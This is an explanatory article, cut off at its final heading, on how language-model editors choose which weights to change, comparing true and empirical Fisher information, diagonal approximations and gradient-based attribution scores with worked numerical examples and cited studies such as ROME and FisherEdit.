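# Fisher information and attribution scores for choosing which weights to change when editing a language model

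## What has to be decided when a model is edited

Model editing means changing some of a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, so that one fact or behaviour, the edit's target, changes and the rest stays as it was. A developer might want a model to name a new president, or might want to remove dangerous knowledge from it, which is called unlearning. Large models have billions of weights, so editors have to choose which ones to change. They often do this by computing a score for each weight, neuron or layer. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to small changes in its weights. Attribution scores assign parts of the model a share of the credit for a particular output. Editors use such scores to decide both which weights to change and which to leave alone.

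### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Seattle". Nearly all such models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token has a vector, and every layer adds to it the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the final vector of the last token.

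Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss. For a prompt x and a desired answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.1. The gradient contains one derivative for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent multiplies each derivative by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats. Derivatives only describe the effect of small changes, so deleting a weight whose derivative is close to zero can still have a large effect.

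### The down-projection as a memory

The classic feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix widens the token's vector, typically fourfold, and the second, the down-projection W, returns it to its original width. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of W is the value that the block adds when the pattern occurs. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed graduate students the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as time ranges or television shows.

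In the same experiments, however, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of each of its individual values. The layer's output usually combines many values, so it is doubtful that a fact is stored in a single key-value pair.

People who edit models mostly use a coarser version of this reading, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The key k is the whole vector that enters W, and the value v is the whole vector that leaves it. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) One matrix can hold many such pairs approximately, so that WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are their values.

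Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), starts by finding k: it runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", reads the vector entering W at the last token of the name, and averages. It then finds v with gradient descent, but on the block's output vector and not on any weights. The search looks for a vector that makes "Paris" likely after the prompt, and an extra term keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the thing remains a tower. What is left is to find a change D such that

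(W + D)k = v

This leaves a great deal open. If W has d rows and m columns, the equation sets d conditions on d × m unknowns, so infinitely many changes satisfy it. The smallest one, in the sum of its squared entries, is

D = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For any other key k′, D shifts the output by (v − Wk) times kᵀk′/kᵀk, so the edit affects other subjects in proportion to how much their keys overlap with the Space Needle's. ROME reduces this side effect by replacing kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both places, where C = KKᵀ is estimated from Wikipedia text. This makes the change smaller along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Both versions give the edited prompt its new answer and differ only in how they affect other prompts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses the same equation as its starting point for models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from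 left to right.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning spills over

The obvious alternative to choosing weights is to fine-tune all of them by running gradient descent on the new sentence. The loss is then computed only on that sentence, so it doesn't measure how the edit changes the model's outputs on other prompts, which use the same weights.

Forgetting of this kind can be severe. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their original models and found that scores on general abilities had fallen by 33.2 percentage points on average. After one model was trained to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals, the share of unrelated requests it recognized as having nothing to do with food fell from 99.6 percent to 10.7 percent. In another example from the paper, a model gave a carbohydrate estimate for "Hello,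 world!". These models were trained on whole specialities rather than single facts, so the size of the drop does not carry over to editing, but the mechanism does. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting tracks the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original on the new task. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the finding is roughly that models forget more the further training moves their outputs.

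Fine-tuning tends to cause this damage, but not always. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a model to use software tools twice, with different training settings. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. Fine-tuning also has a poor reputation in model editing partly because of how researchers have run it. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has memorized it and then move to the next, so later facts overwrite earlier ones. Returning to ordinary repeated passes over all the facts raised one method's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 75.3 to 99.7 percent. But they still decided against tuning all the weights, because it performed poorly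 and disrupted general abilities, and they preserved those abilities best by changing a single matrix. Choosing where to edit therefore seems worthwhile even when the training is done well.

### Measuring an edit

The three standard measures of an edit are efficacy (whether it works on its own prompt), generalization (whether it also works on paraphrases of that prompt), and specificity (whether it leaves neighbouring facts unchanged). For each measure, the table gives an example prompt from the Space Needle edit and the average result that Meng and colleagues obtained with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on a test set of 2,000 false facts.

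| Measure | Prompt | Right answer after the edit | Unedited model | Fine-tuning one layer | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The Space Needle is located in the city of" | Paris | 16.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Generalization | "The Space Needle is in downtown" | Paris | 18.6% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| Specificity | "Pike Place Market is located in the city of" | Seattle | 83.0% | 10.3% | 78.9% |

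Each percentage is the share of cases in which the right answer gets a higher probability than its rival (here, Paris against Seattle). Fine-tuning got its perfect efficacy score by pushing the new answer onto nearly every similar subject, as the last row shows. Two other editing methods in the same study had the same problem. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist.

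Specificity tests check only inputs closely related to the edit, so a model can pass them and still lose its ability to do arithmetic. For this reason, researchers also run general benchmarks, and many editing methods use a reference set of sample data to represent the abilities that an edit should leave unchanged. The set represents only the abilities that its samples exercise.

### Storage, sensitivity and ease

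Most weight editors follow a plan called locate-then-edit. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe it, the editor first identifies the parts of the model that are causally responsible for a fact and then modifies those parts. The plan sounds like common sense, but it runs together three questions that a single score often has to settle at once:

- **Storage:** where in the model is the fact?
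- **Sensitivity:** which weights would do damage if they moved?
- **Ease:** where can the change be made most cheaply?

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory gave an old warning against confusing storage with sensitivity. A radio may howl when a part is removed, but this does not mean that the part's function was to suppress howling. Without it, the radio is a different system, in which all the remaining parts work differently.

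A simple numerical example shows how all three differ. A shop computes each shelf price as r·p + c, where p is the product's catalogue price in a foreign currency, r is the exchange rate, which all products share, and c is a correction for that product alone, normally zero. With r = 0.5, p = 200 and c = 0, a lamp costs 100. To raise the lamp's price to 110, the shop can increase r by 0.05, p by 20 or c by 10.

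The lamp's price is stored in p. Changing r does the most harm, since raising it to 0.55 also raises every other price in the shop by 10 percent. The smallest change that leaves other products alone is in c. A score based on the gradient alone would work badly here. The shelf price moves by 200 per unit of r, 1 per unit of c and 0.5 per unit of p, so the score would rank r first, though it is the most harmful to change, and p last, though it stores the price. If changes are measured as percentages of current values, r and p need the same 10 percent rise, so which number is easiest to change also depends on how change is measured. Changing c has a drawback too, because a stock report that multiplies r by p will still value the lamp at 100.

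Real models seem to behave similarly. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in 160 different places, one at a time, and nearly all gave almost perfect efficacy. If a fact can go in almost anywhere, then success at one place is weak evidence that the fact was there before. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, reached this view by comparing edits with causal tracing, a technique that restores internal activations in a disrupted run to see which ones bring the right answer back. They argue that tracing shows where a model carries information, not where best to intervene. Layers add to the token's vector one after another, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They hypothesize that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The stock report also has a counterpart in real models. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues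 (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that the old fact usually survives a ROME edit, and that switching off a small share of the edited weights brings it back in most cases.

### Two opposite uses of a score

An editor can compute a score on the target and change the weights that score high, on the theory that those weights produce the answer or that small changes to them can alter it. An editor can also compute a score on the reference set and avoid changing the weights that score high, because other abilities depend on them. Both scores may use the same formula, so whether a high score is a reason to change a weight or to leave it alone depends on which data were used.

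Avoidance does not require any assumption about where the fact is stored. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe that changing some weights strongly affects a model's general predictions, while changing others barely does. Their method lets the equation for D determine which weights change, but penalizes changes to the sensitive weights more heavily. AlphaEdit, another protective editor, restricts directions of change instead of single weights.

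The two uses conflict when a weight scores high on both sets of data, which is likely for any weight the model uses for many kinds of input. For example, the exchange rate r scores highest on the lamp alone, but an editor who changes r raises every price in the shop. Suppose the reference set is one sofa with a catalogue price of 300. The sofa's price moves by 300 per unit of r and does not depend on the lamp's p or c, so avoiding weights that affect the sofa rules out r but gives no reason to prefer p over c. Combining the two scores selects c. After that edit, the lamp costs 110, its catalogue price is still 200, and the sofa's price is unchanged.

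## Fisher information and its approximations

Fisher information is the usual measure of sensitivity for editors who want to avoid changing sensitive weights. In statistics, it measures how much information data carry about an unknown parameter. The data carry a lot if a small change in the parameter would noticeably change the data we would expect to see. In a language model, the parameters are the weights, which editors already know, so they use Fisher information to estimate how much changing a weight will change the outputs.

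### The definition

Let w be the list of weights that an edit may change, x a prompt and y a possible answer. The score function is the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

g = ∇ log p(y | x)

(The name is the statisticians' own and has nothing to do with the scores that editors use to rank weights.) When y is the answer in the data, g is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed. The Fisher matrix is the average

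F = E[g gᵀ]

over prompts x from a reference set and answers y drawn from the model's own probabilities. The entry in row i and column j is the average of gᵢgⱼ, so each diagonal entry is the average of one weight's squared gradient.

The average of g itself is zero, because raising some answers' probabilities must lower others by the same total:

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

This holds only when the answers come from the model. Several of the problems below arise because people use other answers.

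### From the matrix to KL divergence

Suppose an edit adds a small change u to the weights. If it changes only a down-projection, u lists the entries of D, and only the part of F that belongs to that matrix matters. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one, for one prompt, is

K(u) = Σ p_w(y) [log p_w(y) − log p_{w+u}(y)]

In an appendix to *FisherEdit*, Yang and colleagues expand this around u = 0, one order at a time.

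1. At u = 0 the two distributions are identical, so K(0) = 0.
2. The first derivative at u = 0 is −Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y), which is zero by the identity above. It has to be, since KL divergence is never negative and u = 0 is therefore its minimum.
3. The second derivative at u = 0 is −Σ p(y) ∇² log p(y). By the chain rule, ∇² log p = ∇²p / p − g gᵀ. Multiplying by p and summing over y turns the first part into ∇² Σ p(y) = ∇²1 = 0. What remains, after the minus sign, is Σ p(y) g gᵀ, the Fisher matrix for this prompt.

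Averaging over the reference set then gives

KL(before, after) ≈ ½ uᵀFu

with an error that shrinks faster than the square of the size of u. The derivation requires probabilities that are twice continuously differentiable in the weights, a set of possible answers that does not depend on the weights, finite averages, and permission to swap derivatives with sums. Softmax, the function that produces a language model's probabilities, gives every token a positive probability, which takes care of the second condition. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, adds that the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from new to old, has the same quadratic term. The direction therefore makes no difference for small edits, though it does for large ones.

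### One weight, worked through

Take a model with a single weight w that answers "yes" with probability p = sigmoid(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). The score is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no". Averaging the squares gives

F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

At w = 1, p is 0.731 and F is 0.197. The table compares ½Fu² with the exact KL divergence.

| Step u | New p | ½Fu² | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.750 | 0.00098 | 0.00097 |
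| +1 | 0.881 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| +4 | 0.993 | 1.57 | 0.77 |
| −4 | 0.047 | 1.57 | 1.66 |

The formula squares the step, so its estimate is the same for +4 and −4. The true value for the upward step is less than half that for the downward step, because F is not constant. F falls to 0.007 as w increases to 5, but as w decreases to −3, F first rises to its maximum of 0.25 at w = 0.

The formula can also underestimate the effect of a change, which is more dangerous for an editor than overestimating it. At w = 5, the model is almost certain of "yes" and F is only 0.0066. A step of −10 reverses the answer, taking p from 0.993 to 0.007. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.33 for this step, but the exact value is 4.93. Because Fisher information is a local measure, a low value shows only that small changes to the weight are harmless.

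Some evidence suggests that editing largely preserves the ranking of weights by Fisher information. Yang and colleagues estimated the diagonal of the Fisher matrix for five layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made 1,000 edits with their method, and estimated it again. The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the layer, and 61 to 71 percent of the weights in the top 1 percent before editing were still there afterward. However, their method limits changes to high-Fisher weights, so a method that changes weights more freely might alter the ranking more.

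### The true Fisher and three relatives

Papers on editing and forgetting use four closely related matrices and sometimes misname them. The matrices are easier to tell apart if we split the model into two parts. The network computes a number zⱼ, called a logit, for each token j in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

| Matrix | What it averages | Where the answers come from |
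|---|---|---|
| Fisher | g gᵀ | the model's own probabilities |
| Empirical Fisher | g gᵀ | the data |
| Hessian | second derivatives of the loss | the data |
| Gauss–Newton | second derivatives of the loss, treating the logits as linear in the weights | no answers needed (for softmax) |

The Hessian H describes how the loss curves, and the Gauss–Newton matrix G is the part of H that remains when one ignores the curvature of the network itself. For a single prediction,

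H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∇²zⱼ

where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, p is the vector of probabilities, and yⱼ is 1 for the token in the data and 0 for all others. The first term is G, and it does not contain y.

The Fisher matrix equals G whenever the loss is the negative log-likelihood over a softmax and the softmax is treated as part of the loss rather than the network. Martens proves this for a wider class of distributions, but the softmax case follows directly from the formula. If the answers come from the model, pⱼ − yⱼ averages to zero, so the second term disappears and the average Hessian equals G.

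When the answers come from the data, G equals H only in special cases, such as when the logits are linear in the weights or when the model fits every answer perfectly, so that pⱼ − yⱼ is zero. In other cases, F is a reasonable approximation to H, and the error shrinks as the model fits better.

The empirical Fisher fits in less neatly. It matches the true Fisher if the answers in the data occur as often as the model predicts, and if there are enough of them to average over. Under those conditions both also match the Hessian. Otherwise it can be far off, even for one weight. Suppose the input is 1 and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99:

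- The true Fisher is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- If the data say "yes", the empirical Fisher is 0.01² = 0.0001, which is 99 times too small.
- If the data say "no", it is 0.99² = 0.98, which is 99 times too large.

The Hessian is 0.0099 in both cases because this model's logit is w. The average would be right if one in a hundred answers in the data set were "no", but wrong if every answer were correct.

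The names are also used inconsistently. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine learning papers call the Fisher, because its prompts come from data even though its answers do not. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) calls the empirical diagonal simply "the Fisher", since it is the standard choice for measuring the importance of weights, so a reader has to check whether the answers used in the gradient came from the data or the model.

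### Why the answers matter for an edit

An edit's new answer is usually one the model finds unlikely, so squared gradients computed on that answer estimate the Fisher information poorly, as in the 0.98 example above. With a single prompt and only two possible answers, this error multiplies every weight's value by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, but with more answers the ranking can change too.

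Suppose that after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" a model gives Seattle a probability of 0.98, Tacoma 0.015 and Paris 0.005, and that it has three weights, each of which raises the logit of one city. The diagonal entries are then as follows.

| Weight | True Fisher | Empirical, answer "Seattle" | Empirical, answer "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.0196 | 0.0004 | 0.960 |
| Tacoma | 0.0148 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
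| Paris | 0.0050 | 0.00003 | 0.990 |

According to the true Fisher, the Paris weight affects the current output least. When the scores are computed on the new answer instead, as in the last column, the Paris weight ranks first and the Tacoma weight has a score near zero. These scores are the squared gradients of the edit's loss, so they show which weights would raise the probability of "Paris" fastest. They don't measure how sensitive the current output is to each weight, and an editor who reads them that way will misjudge which weights are safe to change.

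A protective editor has the opposite problem, because the empirical Fisher gives very little weight to examples the model already does well. The reference set usually consists of such examples, with the right answers as labels. When the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the example gets a ninety-ninth of the weight it should, and at 0.999 it gets about a thousandth. The examples the model gets wrong dominate the average, although an editor has the least reason to preserve the model's behaviour on those. This is directly relevant to current editors, since *FisherEdit* uses an empirical diagonal computed on 1,000 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU.

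### The case against the empirical Fisher

The standard critique of the empirical Fisher is *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019). Natural gradient descent trains a model by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F, so that the size of each step is measured by the change in the output distribution rather than in the weights. Many implementations substitute the empirical Fisher for F, and the paper challenges two arguments for doing so.

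The empirical Fisher is formally a Gauss–Newton matrix if one splits the model at the probability of the observed answer instead of at the logits. But the Gauss–Newton approximation is good because the term it ignores shrinks as the model's errors shrink, and with this split that term doesn't. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with least-squares regression, where the empirical Fisher is the true Fisher with each example's contribution multiplied by its squared error. As the fit becomes perfect, the empirical Fisher therefore goes to zero, while the true Fisher approaches the Hessian.

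The other argument, that the empirical Fisher matches the Fisher once a model has been trained well, holds only if the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. In the paper's logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong at the minimum of the loss whenever the model's assumptions were false, even with plenty of data. These misspecified models were at least 85 percent accurate, against 73 percent for the correctly specified one, so accuracy doesn't indicate whether the approximation holds. Large networks tend to fail the data requirement because they can fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves every individual gradient close to zero.

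Using the empirical Fisher in place of the true Fisher does the most harm in methods that divide by the matrix. Martens gives the example of a single weight with loss ½w². The gradient is w, the true Fisher is 1 and the empirical Fisher is w², so dividing by the empirical Fisher gives a step of 1/w, which grows without limit as w approaches the minimum at zero. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiments on small real data sets, dividing by the empirical Fisher worked well on one data set, gave steps of the wrong size on another, and gave steps in almost the opposite direction to the natural gradient on a third.

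They acknowledge that methods based on the empirical Fisher often work. They tentatively suggest that the matrix measures how noisy the gradient is from one example to the next, and that damping noisy directions helps training for reasons unrelated to curvature. They also reject saving computation as a reason to use the empirical Fisher, because sampling one answer per prompt from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same number of gradients.

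This estimate is unbiased but can be noisy. In the example with p = 0.99, a drawn answer gives 0.0001 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.98 in the remaining one, so even an average over 1,000 draws has a typical error of about 31 percent. Computing the exact average over answers would remove this noise, but it requires a separate gradient for every possible answer, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position.

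### Replies and later tests

*Information Guided Regularization for Fine-tuning Language Models* (2024) disagrees most directly, arguing that the empirical Fisher is approximately the Hessian for a converged pretrained language model. This is the second of the two arguments above, but it is more plausible here than for an image classifier. Ordinary text rarely has only one possible next word, so a pretrained model doesn't drive its loss to zero and has to learn something like the real frequencies. The argument would then hold for text similar to the training data. It is weaker for exam questions with one right answer, and it doesn't support computing the empirical Fisher on an edit's new answer, which doesn't follow those frequencies.

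Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, tested the empirical Fisher on larger models, including T5-base, a language model that they fine-tuned on standard language tasks. They traced its problems to the way its updates lower the loss of every example by the same amount, however well the model has already learned it. Since well-learned examples have small gradients, equal progress on them takes disproportionately large moves. Their improved version makes each example's loss reduction depend on how far the model's predicted probabilities still are from the answer. It came closer to exact natural gradient steps than either the plain empirical Fisher or the one-draw estimate that Kunstner and colleagues recommend. The critique of the empirical Fisher therefore holds up on a language model, though the one-draw estimate, which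 takes little compute, looks less attractive than it did in 2019.

All of this concerns training steps. For penalizing changes to weights, the closest comparison is by van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. Van de Ven trained networks on a sequence of small image tasks with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights with a high Fisher value, and varied only how the diagonal was computed. On the harder benchmark, based on the CIFAR-10 image set, average accuracy over 30 runs was:

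| Diagonal | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all training images | 84.91% | 0.65 |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.57% | 0.72 |
| One answer drawn from the model | 83.77% | 0.72 |
| Empirical | 83.28% | 0.77 |
| Empirical, squared after summing over batches of 128 | 83.38% | 0.66 |
| No penalty | 69.53% | 1.34 |

Van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better and advises using fewer examples before taking any other shortcut. The order of the results fits the theory, but the gap between the exact and empirical versions is 1.6 points, or about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence that the exact version is better. Using any of the diagonals works far better than using none. On an easier benchmark of handwritten digits, all five versions reached about 99 percent, though they needed very different penalty strengths.

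Researchers who try to preserve a model's old abilities have mostly kept using the empirical Fisher. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, cite the critique but still call the empirical Fisher practical for this purpose. They may be right, since a penalty only has to be roughly proportional to the harm. But none of these tests compares the true and empirical diagonals as guides to editing a language model, where the answers differ most from the model's own.

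### Keeping only the diagonal

The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too much to store for a large model. Most editors keep only the diagonal, which reduces the cost of an edit to

½ uᵀFu ≈ ½ Σᵢ Fᵢᵢuᵢ²

The diagonal approximation treats each weight as though it moved alone. In the three-city model, this can make the estimate too high or too low. Raising all three weights by 1 adds the same number to every logit, so the softmax probabilities don't change, but the diagonal formula gives 0.020 instead of zero. If Seattle's weight falls by 1 while Tacoma's rises by 1, the changes reinforce each other. The full quadratic formula gives 0.032, while the diagonal formula gives only 0.017. Methods such as K-FAC, which stores a layer's Fisher matrix as two smaller matrices, keep some of these interactions.

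The diagonal also depends on how the model's weights are scaled, whereas Garg and colleagues prove that uᵀFu does not. For example, a feed-forward block may use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling one row of the first matrix, along with its bias if it has one, and halving the matching column of the down-projection leaves every output of the model unchanged. But the Fisher values in that column become four times as large, because each weight there now multiplies an input twice as big. An editor who picks or protects the top 1 percent of weights could therefore choose different ones in two models that behave identically. A penalty of the form Fᵢᵢuᵢ² avoids this particular problem, because an equivalent change to the column is now half as large and the factors cancel.

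### Squaring before averaging

Computing the diagonal requires squaring each example's gradient before averaging. If a weight has a gradient of +3 on one example and −3 on another, the mean of the squares is 9, but the square of the mean is 0, even though the weight matters for both examples. Training stops making progress when the gradients on the training data cancel out on average, so squaring the average over a large sample of that data would give nearly zero for every weight of a well-trained model, however important the weight.

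The difference between the two calculations consists of cross terms:

(Σₙ gₙ)² = Σₙ gₙ² + Σₙ≠ₘ gₙgₘ

If the model samples the answers independently, each gₙ has mean zero, so the cross terms also average to zero. Squaring the sum then gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the same diagonal, up to a known scale factor if the software averages over the batch. If the answers come from the data, the cross terms need not average to zero, and the estimate can be biased. The same applies to the tokens within a single answer, because the answer's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients.

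People square the combined gradient of a batch, rather than each example's gradient, because common software returns only the combined gradient and processing examples one at a time is slow. Van de Ven found this shortcut in two popular continual-learning libraries and suspects it is the most widely used way to estimate Fisher information. *FisherEdit* instead processes each example individually.

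In practice the shortcut has done less harm than the algebra suggests. In van de Ven's table it performed as well as the ordinary empirical diagonal. Li and colleagues reused the running average of squared batch gradients that Adam, the most common training algorithm, already computes. In six settings, four of them with the language models T5, RoBERTa and BERT, it performed about as well as a properly computed empirical diagonal. One test used the values to choose which half of BERT's weights to keep as fine-tuned and which half to reset to their pretrained values, and the results were almost identical. The scale of the values does matter when they are used in a penalty. When Li and colleagues used the recycled values this way without readjusting the penalty's strength, accuracy on a sequence of image tasks fell from 76.0 to 61.5 percent, and readjusting brought it back to 75.3. An editor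 who penalizes changes, rather than only ranking weights, therefore has to tune the penalty again whenever the way of computing the diagonal changes.

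## Attribution scores and how they differ from Fisher information

Someone changing one fact in a model may want to know which weights contribute to a particular answer, and attribution scores try to measure that. Most of them start from gradients, as Fisher information does. But Fisher information squares each gradient, so it can't distinguish a weight that supports an answer from one that works against it, whereas attribution scores usually keep the sign. They also tend to multiply the gradient by a specific change in the weight, such as the change that would set it to zero.

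In the table, M is the output to explain, such as the probability of "Seattle". L is the loss, w is one weight, and k is an activation, a number the model computes while it processes a prompt.

| Score | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | size of ∂M/∂w | How fast does M change as the weight moves? |
| Gradient times weight | w · ∂M/∂w | Roughly how much of M would disappear if the weight were zero? |
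| Optimal Brain Damage | ½ w² · ∂²L/∂w² | Roughly how much would the loss rise if the weight were zero? |
| Integrated gradients | (w − w₀) × average of ∂M/∂w on the way from w₀ to w | How much of the difference from a baseline belongs to this weight? |
| Attribution patching | (k′ − k) · ∂M/∂k | Roughly how much would M change if the activation had its value from another prompt? |
| Causal tracing | M(disrupted run, k restored) − M(disrupted run) | How much of the answer comes back with this activation? |

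### Deleting a weight

In the shop example, a lamp costs r·p + c, with r = 0.5, p = 200 and c = 0. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 100 for r, 100 for p and 0 for c. Each result is exactly how much the price would fall if the shop set only that number to zero, because the price is a straight-line function of each one. For other functions, gradient times weight is only the first term of a Taylor series for the change.

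Every score based on deletion can miss the best place to make an edit. Here that place is the correction, c, but its score is zero because deleting it would have no effect while it contributes nothing.

Gradient times weight has another problem when M is the average training loss, because a trained model's average gradient is close to zero for every weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), who wanted to shrink networks by deleting the least useful weights, therefore used the next term of the series in *Optimal Brain Damage*. For a set of small changes uᵢ, the loss changes by

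ΔL = Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ)uᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + higher-order terms

where hᵢⱼ are the entries of the Hessian. They dropped the gradient term because training had converged, and they also dropped the interactions between weights and the higher-order terms. Deleting a weight means uᵢ = −wᵢ, which leaves ½hᵢᵢwᵢ². If we replace hᵢᵢ with Fᵢᵢ, this becomes the diagonal Fisher's estimate of the KL divergence that the deletion would cause. The diagonal Fisher value alone measures harm per squared unit of change. The Optimal Brain Damage score also takes into account how far the weight has to move to reach zero.

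Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 weights. The predicted loss matched the real one until they had deleted about 30 percent of the weights. After that, the interactions and higher-order terms that the score omits mattered too much, although with retraining they could delete 60 percent with almost no increase in loss. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept all the second derivatives and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. In model editing, the loss on the new answer is also far from its minimum, so the gradient term that Le Cun and colleagues dropped can be the largest one.

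### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual values x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

They applied this to inputs, such as the pixels of an image with a black image as the baseline, but the formula works equally well for activations or weights. By the chain rule, the integrands for all the xᵢ add up to the rate at which F changes along the path, so the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness.

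In the shop, with all three numbers at zero as the baseline, r and p grow together along the path. The derivative with respect to r is 200α, which averages 100, so the attribution for r is 0.5 × 100 = 50. The attribution for p is also 50, and the two add up to the lamp's price of 100. Gradient times value gave 100 for each, a total of twice the price.

Completeness guarantees that the attributions sum to the right total, but how that total is divided among the inputs depends on convention. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value, another standard method, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

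### Scoring activations instead of weights

Activation patching tests a part of the model directly. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one controlled way, runs the model on one, and replaces a single activation with its value from the other. The change in M is that activation's effect. The test is exact but needs a separate run for every activation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights.

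Neel Nanda's post *Attribution Patching* introduced the approximation in the table, which takes little compute. It multiplies activations from two ordinary runs by gradients from one backward pass to give an estimate for every activation at once. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the product with a neuron that responds strongly to "keys" and weakly to "key". The neuron scores high only if its response also affects what the model predicts. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to select the highest-scoring activations, then patching those exactly.

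The weights stay fixed in all of this, but in a feed-forward block there is a simple link between the two kinds of score. A neuron is one entry kᵢ of the vector that enters the down-projection W, and column i of W multiplies only that entry. Write bⱼ for the derivative of M with respect to the block's j-th output. Then ∂M/∂Wⱼᵢ = bⱼkᵢ, and adding up gradient times weight over the column gives

Σⱼ Wⱼᵢbⱼkᵢ = kᵢ · ∂M/∂kᵢ

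for one token. An editor who ranks neurons by activation times gradient is therefore also ranking the columns of W by their total gradient times weight.

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose where ROME edits, works on whole activation vectors:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and record the vector at every token and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
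3. Repeat the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded vector each time, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The result is a map of tokens and layers, with no score for any weight. To choose a matrix from the map, an editor has to assume that the matrix that writes an important vector also stores the fact. Meng and colleagues concluded from their maps that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall a fact and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the procedure and found that many individual facts don't show this division.

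### A saturated weight

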